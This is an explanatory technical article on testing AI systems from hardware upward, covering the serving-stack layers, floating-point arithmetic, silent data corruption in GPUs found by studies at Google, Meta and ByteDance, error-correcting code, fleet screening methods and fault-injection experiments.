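# Component and hardware testing of AI systems, and what it shows about the whole system

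## What bottom-up verification of an AI system involves

In bottom-up verification, engineers test a system's smallest parts against their specifications, join the parts that pass, test the assembly, and continue until they have tested the whole system. In NASA's systems engineering process, for example, a team builds a product, verifies and validates it, and then hands it over for use at the next level up of the system, or to the customer.

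An AI system has levels too. A chatbot uses a large language model, which is a network of simple calculations that engineers have trained on text to predict what comes next. The model is software that runs on specialised chips, sometimes thousands of them. Companies with many of these chips test them throughout their working lives and publish some of the results. It is harder to say how far those results bear on the chatbot's behaviour, and doing so precisely requires some technical terms.

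### One request on its way down

When a person types a question into a chat application, the application joins it to the earlier conversation and to standing instructions from the company that runs the application, then sends everything to a model server. This software picks a machine, groups requests that can run together, and turns the model's output back into text. The model is a trained network, which consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed order of operations for combining them with the input. It outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The server draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token.

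The network specifies arithmetic, but a chip needs machine instructions. These come from kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on an accelerator chip, and from a compiler, which translates the operations and rearranges them to run fast. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's Claude models are too large for one chip and are split across tens of chips or more, so partial results must cross the links between chips before the model outputs a single token. At the lowest level, the chips multiply and add, and memory holds the weights and intermediate values.

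Anthropic wrote the postmortem because three bugs in different places along this path overlapped in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs (Google's accelerator chips) occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, such as Thai characters in reply to an English question. A compiler bug could drop the most probable token from the candidates. The reports looked to Anthropic's engineers like random, inconsistent degradation. The company attributes all of it to infrastructure, which means that answers can get worse even when the network is exactly as its developers trained it.

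Each layer therefore needs its own idea of "correct", and its own test oracle: whatever decides whether an output is right.

| Layer | What "correct" means | Test oracle | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The answer serves the person's purpose and does no harm | Human judgement, or written criteria that stand in for it | Trials with users, scripted tasks, attempts at misuse |
| Model server | The request reaches the right model with the right settings, and the token choice follows the sampling rule | The intended configuration; a simpler reference program | Replayed requests, comparison between platforms, release to a small first group of users |
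| Trained network | Outputs reach a required standard on relevant inputs | Labelled answers or graders | Benchmarks, examination of the network's internal parts |
| Kernels and compiler | The result matches the mathematical operation, within a tolerance for rounding | A slower, trusted implementation, often at higher precision | Comparison over many input sizes and values |
| Links | Every value arrives unchanged and on time | Checksums and sums known in advance | Transfers and joint calculations between chips |
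| Chips and memory | Each instruction gives its specified result; each memory cell returns what the program stored | A golden reference, meaning a result that engineers trust as correct | Test programs, memory patterns, stress before service |

The criteria for a correct result become less exact toward the top of the table. A memory cell either returns the right bit or does not, a kernel's output is correct to within a tolerance, and two sensible graders may disagree about whether an answer helped someone. This is a decent argument for testing from the bottom, because a test of the finished answer can miss a defect that a direct test of the kernel might expose. Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks failed to capture the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

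### Levels of testing, and the specification behind them

Component testing means testing one part by itself. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this at the lowest layer with 63 small programs for a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator). Each program tests a single operation in a single number format. After each run on a simulated faulty chip, they compare the contents of memory bit by bit with those from a fault-free simulation, which is called the golden reference.

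Integration testing examines how parts that already work individually work together. SEBoK's *System Verification*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes it as a check of every interface and interaction between the elements. Anthropic's routing error was an integration fault. It lay in how requests were matched to servers, so a test of one server on its own would be unlikely to find it. System testing then checks the whole system under conditions that resemble real use. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022), from a body that certifies software testers, lists an additional test level for machine learning, "ML model testing", which checks whether a model meets its required performance criteria.

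Everything described so far is verification, which NASA describes as proving that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product does what people need it to do, in the environment where they will use it. A bridge can meet every clause of its contract and still fail validation if it crosses the wrong river.

The distinction assumes that somebody has written a specification. Chips have detailed written specifications, but trained networks do not. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, whereas a conventional component would have a written functional description. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification always has gaps. Engineers can verify that a kernel multiplies matrices, but they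 have no comparable description against which to verify that a network answers questions well, so tests at that layer measure performance on samples.

### The arithmetic underneath

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the chip takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products; the sum is one entry of the result C:

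C_ij = A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_in·B_nj

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each in the standard way takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers. Chips commonly offer a more general operation, αAB + βC, which scales the product and adds it to a scaled existing matrix. Tung and colleagues use this form to test multiplication and addition separately. They set β to zero to test multiplication alone, and in other runs they replace B with the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), which leaves only an addition.

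The numbers themselves are in floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign s, a group of bits gives the exponent e, and the rest, the mantissa m, gives the digits. In the 32-bit format, FP32, an ordinary value is

(−1)^s × (1 + m/2²³) × 2^(e−127)

Shorter formats save memory and time, and pay for it in range or in precision.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
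|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |

The effect of a wrong bit depends heavily on its position. In FP32, flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. An exponent of all ones represents either infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

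Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In FP32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format doesn't have enough precision to store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. Two correct kernels can therefore produce results that differ in the last digits. This is usually harmless, but Anthropic found a case in December 2024 where it was not. Its models computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler moved some of the operations to FP32. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes produced different results, and that token was dropped.

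A model does this arithmetic during both inference and training. During inference, when the model is in use, the weights stay fixed and the input passes through the network once for each new token. Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction on a piece of text, a formula scores how wrong it was, and a backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would change as each weight increases. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the score and repeats the process over a vast amount of text.

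No single chip could train one of the largest AI models in a useful time. Tung and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take one GPU of the type then in use nearly 300 years. Ten thousand of them would need about eleven days if communication between them took no time. Models this large also need more memory than one chip has. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a standard 80-gigabyte H100 chip. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train it.

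During training, the chips process different pieces of text and then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, a communication step that gives every chip the combined result. Because the chips work in lockstep, one broken component can halt the entire run, as Meta (2025) notes, and a wrong value that looks plausible is passed to the other chips as if it were correct. During inference, a faulty chip affects only the requests that pass through it, though at Meta's scale that can still mean thousands of users.

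### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though people often use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, such as a damaged wire, a programming mistake or a wrong setting.

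These definitions apply at each level, because when a component fails, the system that uses it has a fault. Suppose a manufacturing defect leaves a wire inside a multiplier stuck at 1. The fault is dormant as long as the calculation would have put a 1 there anyway. When a pair of numbers needs a 0 there, the product comes out wrong, which is an error inside the chip. When the chip delivers the wrong product to the kernel, the chip has failed, and the network has a fault. The network's later calculations may pass the error on or make it negligible. If the most probable token stays the same and the server picks it, the user sees no effect. If a wrong figure appears in the answer, the whole system has failed.

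A service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, and attribute it to a fault in the specification. This chain from the wire upward does not cover such cases.

Hardware faults also differ in how long they last, and this determines which tests work. A transient fault is temporary and leaves the chip sound. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, gives cosmic rays and electromagnetic interference as common causes. A permanent fault stays until someone replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes in the same part, typically because the weakness shows only at some temperature, voltage or load. Repeating a calculation will usually expose a transient fault, since the second answer differs from the first. A permanent fault can give the same wrong answer twice, so the tester needs a different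 chip or a stored correct result for comparison. An intermittent fault may give two different answers or the same wrong answer twice.

(Usage is loose, unfortunately. Meta files load-dependent faults and overheating under "transient", so its transient category can include chips with a lasting weakness. Avižienis and colleagues stretch "intermittent" to cover transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce software bugs alike.)

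Whatever its duration, a hardware fault ends in one of four ways. Tung and colleagues take the list from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that works on shared hardware standards:

- *No effect*, or benign: the program's output is the same as it would have been.
- *Corrected*: a protection mechanism finds the error and repairs it. The usual one is error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair some bit flips.
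- *Detected but not correctable*: the hardware raises an alarm and cannot restore the right value. The program typically stops.
- *Silent data corruption* (SDC): the output is wrong and no alarm sounds.

A fault's effect depends as much on the program and the protection as on the fault itself, and the same stuck wire can be harmless in one calculation and silently corrupt the next. ECC protects values while they are in memory, so it does not catch a wrong value that the chip computed and then stored correctly. The GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated had ECC on its caches and memory, yet the injected faults still produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, against 28,000 in which the hardware raised an alarm or the program hung. The simulation deliberately favoured faults the test programs could reach, so these counts do not measure how often real chips go wrong, but they do show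 that silent corruption is common when a fault in the logic has an effect. Screening a fleet of chips is largely an effort to find the parts that fail this way.

### From passed tests to trust

Test results can serve as evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. The National Academies describe the version in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, where it is called a safety case. Every safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A log of passed chip tests is evidence, but the argument must also show why those results support a conclusion about the system.

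The simplest form of bottom-up reasoning is that the system can be trusted because every part has passed its tests. A later section examines whether this inference holds. The inference needs at least the following premises.

1. The tests of each part reach the faults that matter in use. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, enough to occupy a tester for 585 years at a billion a second, so every pass rests on a sample.
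2. The oracle is right. A golden reference from a defective chip would approve defective results.
3. The part stays as it was on the day of the test. Meta reports that a device may begin to miscompute only after months of use.
4. The tested version is the one in service, with the same settings, compiler and batch sizes.
5. The parts work together as they worked apart, and the tests cover the interfaces between them.
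6. The specifications of the parts, taken together, add up to the specification of the system. For this the trained network must have a specification that can take its place beside the others.
7. The system's specification describes what its users, and the people whom it affects, actually need.

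## Finding defective chips and memory

A processor is tested at the factory, again when a company installs it, and then at intervals while it is in service, but some defective chips still pass. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million processors in Google's data centres have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed. The industry expects at most 500. Around 1,000 of the 5,000 can corrupt data silently, meaning that they sometimes calculate wrongly without raising an alarm. Meta gives roughly the same rate, one device in a thousand. At that rate, a training run on 16,000 GPUs would include about 16 such devices.

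### Tests at the factory

Manufacturers can't test a chip on every program it may run, so factory tests concentrate on the wiring. A processor's logic contains many flip-flops, one-bit storage cells that hold a value from one clock tick to the next. In a scan test, the chip switches to a test mode that connects the flip-flops into long chains. The test machine shifts a software-generated pattern of ones and zeros into the chains, lets the logic run for one tick, then shifts the result out and compares it with the result predicted by a simulation.

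The patterns target particular kinds of fault. The simplest is the stuck-at fault, such as a wire inside a multiplier that always carries a 1. A pattern finds it by trying to set that wire to 0 and setting the surrounding logic so that the wrong value reaches a flip-flop, where the test machine can read it. Finding a delay fault, which makes a signal arrive late, takes two patterns in a row. The first sets the wire to 0, the second switches it to 1, and the chip stores the result one clock tick later at full speed. If the signal is late, the flip-flop stores the old value.

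Defects that cause small delays are harder to find. If a clock tick lasts 500 picoseconds and a defect adds 50, a path that normally needs 470 picoseconds produces a wrong result, but a path that needs 300 is unaffected. Janusz Rajski of Siemens EDA says silent errors usually come from weak transistors and partial breaks in the wiring, both of which cause small delays. He is quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, a trade-press survey that mostly quotes suppliers of test equipment and software. Whether a test detects these defects can depend on voltage and temperature. In the same article, Adam Cron of Synopsys says some defects show up in the cold and others in the heat, so thorough testing would mean repeating the tests under many conditions, but there is rarely time. Mitra and colleagues report that manufacturers often regard more than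 several minutes of testing per chip as impractical.

Chips also carry test circuits of their own. With built-in self-test, a circuit on the chip generates the patterns and checks the responses, so the test needs no outside machine and can run every time a server starts. For memory, the circuit writes ones and zeros to each cell and reads them back, going up through the addresses and then down, so that a cell that disturbs its neighbour also shows up. Steve Pateras of Synopsys calls the start-up version a sanity check. He argues that 80% or 90% coverage is too little for anyone worried about silent corruption, and that data centres should run the full factory patterns in the field, daily or monthly as needed. (His company sells the means to do so.)

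Burn-in is meant to catch chips that would pass a test but fail soon afterwards. The manufacturer runs chips hot and at raised voltage so that weak parts fail sooner, then tests them again. Burn-in does not prevent all such failures. Google sends a small share of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and 29% of those failed factory tests they had once passed, even though manufacturers use burn-in. Google picks the chips that look most instructive, so the 29% may not hold for defective chips in general.

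Manufacturers also run system-level tests, which put real workloads on the finished chip. These tests can find faults that no one thought to model. However, the long ones take hours, and Rajski points out that engineers must write the tests by hand and cannot say what share of possible faults they cover.

### What error-correcting code protects

Even a sound memory cell can suffer a transient fault, so memory needs error-correcting code (ECC) during use as well as testing beforehand. In a small example, four data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, and the memory controller fills positions 1, 2 and 4 with check bits. It sets the bit in position 1 so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain an even number of ones. The bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the bit in position 4 does so for positions 4 to 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, the checks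 at positions 2 and 4 fail and the check at position 1 passes. Adding the positions of the failed checks, 2 + 4, gives 6, the position of the bit that the controller has to flip back.

One extra bit that covers the whole word lets the controller tell single flips from double ones. A single flip makes the total number of ones odd, and the controller repairs it. Two flips leave the total even but make some of the other checks fail, so the controller raises an alarm. Three flips can look like one, and the controller then changes a correct bit and passes on wrong data without an alarm. Real memories use longer words, commonly 64 data bits with eight check bits.

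ECC protects only stored data, so if a faulty multiplier computes 7 × 8 as 57, the controller generates valid check bits for 57. ECC can also miss faults in control logic. If a fault makes the chip read from the wrong address, the chip may receive an intact word from a different calculation, with check bits that match.

Some processors check their arithmetic, for example by comparing remainders. To check 17 × 23 = 391, a small circuit divides each number by 3 and keeps the remainder. Both 17 and 23 leave 2. Multiplying those remainders gives 4, which leaves 1, and 391 also leaves 1, so the product passes. A wrong product that leaves 1 would pass too. A second copy of the multiplier would catch almost every error, but it would use a lot of chip area and energy. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that on GPUs, the paths that do the computing have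 fewer built-in checks than the links between chips.

The study by Lei and colleagues comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which trains language models on large GPU clusters. A second ByteDance team, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), concluded in *SDCs in the Wild* that memory was not the source of the silent corruption in its cases, because ECC protected it. Lei and colleagues found an exception. A GPU saved a number during the forward pass and read it back during the backward pass with one bit changed, and ECC neither corrected nor reported the error. ECC should repair a single flipped bit, so they suspect that the protection itself had failed. This is only one case, but if the ECC circuit is broken, a count of zero ECC errors is weak evidence that the memory is working correctly.

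### From installation to screening in service

In 2022 Meta reported that a new server processor is usually tested for a few hours by its vendor, then for a couple of days at best, partly on samples, by the company that assembles the servers. The buyer then runs acceptance tests before putting the machine into use. Mitra and colleagues give figures for one server type that Google uses in large numbers. A few days of tests after installation found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified, and tests while the machines were in use found another 29%. Software that looks for suspicious events such as crashes found 49%, and checks that programmers had written into important services found the last 10%. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each method could find only the defective machines that earlier ones had missed.

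*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper by engineers at Meta, treats any downtime for tests in a production fleet as a loss of efficiency. It describes one scheme that tests machines already out of service for maintenance. This adds little downtime, but a machine is tested only when it happens to need maintenance. Another scheme takes every machine out of service on a timer, for example every 15 days. This tests the whole fleet but takes up a lot of working time.

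Meta now combines three mechanisms to find defective chips. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are down for an upgrade or repair, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live workloads, and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel works without tests, by analysing the exceptions that applications raise in the operating system's kernel and looking for processor cores that account for an unusual number of them.

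Tests can be longer and more intrusive when a machine is out of service, but a chip that goes bad the day after a test may stay in use until the next one. Ripple shortens that gap by testing machines while they do real work. It also covers conditions that don't occur on an idle machine, such as the switch from one operating mode to another. However, its tests have to be short, and a test that leaves settings changed can slow the work running alongside it.

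Meta's figures from 2022, which concern CPUs, show what each contributed at the time. A machine then came up for a Fleetscanner test about once in 180 days, and the tests averaged roughly a minute. About 70% of the faults were within reach of both methods, and Ripple found these within 15 days, where Fleetscanner needed about six months. Another 23% turned up only in Fleetscanner's tests and 7% only in Ripple's. (The text of the same post credits the whole remaining 30% to out-of-service testing, which does not match its own table.)

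Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms test-based methods by 41%. The 49% that Google found through suspicious events is consistent with this, at least for servers in general. The approach did much worse when Zheng and colleagues applied it to defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, detecting 17.5% of them. It depends on a wrong result causing a visible problem, and a slightly wrong number in the middle of a training run usually doesn't.

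### When and where GPUs go wrong

In the most detailed study of such GPUs so far, Zheng and colleagues collected 23 from ByteDance's production clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs. The team ran the same calculations on these GPUs and on healthy ones, then compared the results bit by bit.

Zheng and colleagues also traced when ByteDance's confirmed cases were first detected. Burn-in before deployment caught 25%. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and about 40% around the one-year mark. They attribute this pattern to wear from heavy computation, which gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they produce arithmetic errors. The vendor's analysis supports this explanation, as does the team's observation that a GPU's error rate usually climbs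 once errors begin.

Other sources put more emphasis on manufacturing defects. Semiconductor Engineering cites an industry belief that about 80% of silent corruption comes from defects present from the start. Mitra and colleagues do not expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause of failures that develop in service, since they usually see these failures long before the end of a chip's expected lifetime. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because a GPU that fails after a year has also failed early in its life. The rest is hard to settle from failure dates, which record only when someone first noticed an error. A GPU that fails only on unusual inputs could have been defective for a year before it received any. Rising error rates are better evidence of wear, though they don't show how many of the late failures began with wear. The distinction makes little difference to the operator, because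 most of the defective GPUs were in service before anyone knew they were defective.

The first kernel to fail varied widely across the 23 GPUs. Plain matrix multiplication, which many stress tests run in a loop, failed first on only four. A kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, failed first on another four. FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to the others), failed first on three. Six other kernels, including one that only computes averages, each failed first on two.

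The team tried different number formats on the GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's GPUs have general arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, and Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices quickly.

| GPU | FP32 (CUDA cores) | FP64 (CUDA cores) | bfloat16 and FP16 (Tensor Cores) | TF32 and INT8 (Tensor Cores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
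| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

FP64 is a 64-bit floating-point format, TF32 is a shortened version of FP32, and INT8 stores small whole numbers. All four GPUs gave correct results in bfloat16 and FP16, so a stress test using only those formats would have passed them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that units for high-precision arithmetic fail more because they are larger and have more transistors. That is plausible, but four GPUs are too few to establish it. Lei and colleagues also traced one of the faults they studied to a matrix unit multiplying in bfloat16, while the ordinary arithmetic units beside it gave correct answers on the same inputs.

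The input values also mattered. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplication repeatedly on three of the GPUs with input values of different sizes. In FP32, two of them made errors across the whole range, and the third made errors only within certain bands of values. The size of the errors also varied. One GPU's average error stayed below 0.001, while another's reached the thousands.

None of this appeared in the usual health readings. The count of ECC errors was unrelated to the corruption, and clock speeds, temperatures, status registers, performance counters and hardware exceptions all looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the only way to find these GPUs is to check the results they produce.

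Lei and colleagues found that the errors can be irregular. They trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU with a known fault, and one run produced a different result. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated that operation about 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a value close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. When they scaled the input matrices up or down, the errors appeared only in certain ranges.

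The paper gives the error rate as 2 × 10⁻⁹ without a unit. The figure makes sense per entry of the output matrix, but not per repetition. Three different wrong answers in 920,000 repetitions require at least three errors, or about three in a million, which is more than a thousand times the stated rate. An output matrix in another of the paper's cases had 768 × 2,048 entries, about 1.6 million. If this one was similar in size, the repetitions produced around 1.4 trillion entries, and an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would mean roughly 2,900 wrong ones.

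A fault that causes errors irregularly can still be permanent. Lei and colleagues could trigger every corruption they detected again on the same GPU, after anywhere from seconds to days. *ITHICA* (2026) reports the same pattern in CPUs, where the most harmful defects cause inconsistent errors, and uses this inconsistency to find defects by adding checks on individual instructions to ordinary programs. These checks don't need a known correct result, because a defective CPU can give a different answer when it repeats an instruction.

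### How many runs a test needs

Irregular errors make the length of a test important. Suppose a fault produces a wrong result with probability p each time the GPU runs the test, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all come out right is (1−p)^n, so the chance of catching the fault is

1 − (1−p)^n

For a 95% chance of catching the defect, the chance of missing it in all n runs, (1−p)^n, has to be 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1−p) is close to −p for small p, the tester needs about 3/p runs.

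| Probability of an error per run | Runs for a 95% chance of detection | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (one run in 50) | 150 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 8.3 hours |
| 0.000001% (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 9.5 years |

The last row uses the lowest rate that Zheng and colleagues report. They replayed the workload that raised the alarm and counted how often the result was wrong, finding rates from 100% down to 10⁻⁸. The lowest rate is a little puzzling, because they would need around 100 million replays on the same GPU to see even one error. They say they confirm a defective GPU within an hour, which would leave 36 microseconds for each replay. Perhaps that GPU took far longer, or perhaps the rate counts something smaller than a whole replay, as Lei and colleagues' rate does.

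The middle row is closer to what operators do. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU fault that depended on the type of data and would not reproduce reliably. Finding the machines responsible took more than eight hours of stress testing. Every GPU has to complete its own runs, so screening 10,000 GPUs for 8.3 hours each uses 83,000 GPU-hours. A factory has only minutes for testing, but the median silently corrupting CPU in Google's tests gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking.

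By the same formula, after 30,000 correct runs the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.01%, but only for that test, on those inputs and under those conditions. These limits matter more than the number, because a GPU may fail only in a range of values that the test never uses. In that case p is zero during the test, and no number of runs will reveal the fault. Zheng and colleagues therefore reject a fixed-length stress test as a criterion for accepting GPUs, and their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, replays the training job that went wrong.

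### Two ByteDance figures that seem to conflict

Two teams at the same company tested defective GPUs themselves, and their results are much closer together than their general claims suggest. Zheng and colleagues write that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues, writing in the same year, say that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite, Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), finds about 70%.

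| Reported by | Test | Machines tested | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA EUD | ByteDance production; number not given | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | NVIDIA EUD | Confirmed defective GPUs, apparently 40 | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, which loops matrix multiplication | The same | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose corruption | The same | 37.5% |
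| Lei and colleagues | The vendor's diagnostics, run for hours | Eight machines that had passed earlier stress tests | 25% |

Lei and colleagues cite the 70% from Wan and colleagues, who state it in one sentence without saying how many GPUs they tested or how they knew which ones were defective. In their own trial, Lei and colleagues found that vendor diagnostics detected two machines out of eight. The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' comparison all correspond to whole numbers of GPUs if the total is 40, the number SDCHunter had found by then. In that case, EUD found 12.

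Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to how the machines were selected. ByteDance runs strict stress tests on every GPU before training, and the eight they studied had passed. If a delivery contains 100 defective GPUs and the entrance test finds 70, the 30 that go into service are the ones it missed. Repeating the test on those 30 a few months later will find few of them, though it may find some because faults get worse and irregular ones sometimes show up on a second try. A suite can therefore find 70% of defective GPUs on arrival and 25% or 30% of those already in service.

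This probably also explains most of Zheng and colleagues' result, since their GPUs came from clusters in use, though they don't say which tests each one had passed. All of these percentages also leave out defective GPUs that every method missed, because the total includes only those that some method has already caught. SDCHunter scores 100% in Zheng and colleagues' comparison partly because it supplied the list of defective GPUs.

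In a cluster already in service, EUD will probably find closer to 30% of defective GPUs than 70%. If 16 of 16,000 GPUs are defective, about 11 would remain in use at a 30% detection rate, compared with about 5 at 70%.

### Taking a chip out of service

When a test finds a defective chip, the operator removes it and the vendor usually replaces it. Google sends fewer than 10% back for detailed analysis. For 36% of those, the vendor could not reproduce the fault. Vendors often cannot run a customer's full workload, and when several chips fail together, Google may have to send the whole group, including healthy ones. In 18% of cases, the vendor developed a new test that will catch similar defects, and in another 10% it understood the gap in its testing but had not yet closed it. A further 7% arrived damaged.

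A chip that passes a repeat test may still be defective, so an operator who relies on that test could put a bad chip back to work. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had failed a diagnostic because of a memory fault, and it then passed every offline test. A month later the corruption returned, and the diagnostic reported the same fault.

Wan and colleagues report that false alarms from EUD and network diagnostics also led operators to remove healthy machines for unnecessary stress tests, with a minor effect on the cluster. In one case, EUD removed a limit that engineers had set on the clock frequency, and this slowed the GPUs during training.

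Rajski says companies want to keep servers for four or five years instead of two or three, and need to know which ones are still sound. ByteDance's figures cover roughly the first year of service, so they don't show how many GPUs will start to miscalculate in the fourth year.

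## How a hardware fault changes what a model computes

When a defective GPU passes its tests and returns to work, its wrong results become inputs to the model's later computations. Real defective GPUs are hard to study because few people outside the largest operators have access to any, and the errors are intermittent. Most studies therefore use fault injection, in which researchers deliberately introduce a fault in a simulated chip or in software and observe its effects.

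### How researchers inject a fault

The experimenter begins with a fault model, which is a rule for what goes wrong. A wire may stay at 1 for the whole run, or one bit of one number may flip once. The experimenter then chooses the site, such as a particular wire in a multiplier or a particular layer of a network, and the workload, meaning the program and its data. The workload runs once without the fault, to get a golden reference, and once with the fault. Everything else has to stay the same, including the random numbers, or ordinary variation between runs will look like an effect of the fault.

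The last step is to compare the two runs and classify the outcome. Tung and colleagues count a run as hung if it takes more than twice as long as the fault-free run, and as detected if the simulated GPU raises an exception. Otherwise, they compare the output memory of the two runs and classify the outcome as silent corruption if it differs or no effect if it matches. Engineers say that the program masked a fault that had no effect.

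Tung and colleagues simulated the GPU at the level of individual logic gates, which captures how an error actually spreads through the circuits. The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours, or about 340 years on a single simulator, even though each program performed only a single operation, so training a language model this way is impractical. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes a much faster method. Its software injector, LLMFI, flips a bit in a weight or in a layer's output while the model runs on an ordinary GPU. This adds 10 to 15% to the running time, so a prompt that takes about 0.8 seconds takes about 0.9. But the experimenter has to guess which numbers a broken circuit would change, and how.

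Two other teams work between these extremes. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flip a bit in the input to a GPU's matrix-multiply instruction and restore it afterwards, so the error spreads through real hardware. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulate faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100, record over 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replay them in real training runs.

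### One wrong bit in a bfloat16 number

Developers often train models in bfloat16. The formula for its values differs from the one for FP32 only in the length of the mantissa:

(−1)^s × (1 + m/2⁷) × 2^(e−127)

For the number 0.5, the sign s is 0, the stored exponent e is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the mantissa m is 0. Flipping a single bit gives these values:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Stored exponent afterwards | New value |
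|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 126 | 0.50390625 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 126 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 126 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 62 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the two highest exponent bits has opposite effects because one was 0 and the other was 1. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), changing bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to the stored exponent, which multiplies the value by 2^(2^j). Changing it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. For bit 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸. Bit 7 is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights and gradients, so flipping it nearly always produces a very large value. If the number was between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or NaN.

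### What a broken circuit writes to memory

An injector that flips a random bit in a bfloat16 number hits the exponent half the time. The circuits that Tung and colleagues simulated behaved differently. Their 25,000 or so cases of silent corruption contained about 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Finite but incorrect | 48.31% |
| Infinity, positive or negative | 0.62% |
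| NaN | 0.39% |

The zeros come mainly from faults in control logic, which can stop a calculation from running. They also partly reflect the set-up, because the output memory held zeros at the start and a calculation that never ran left them unchanged. In a real program, that memory might hold old data instead.

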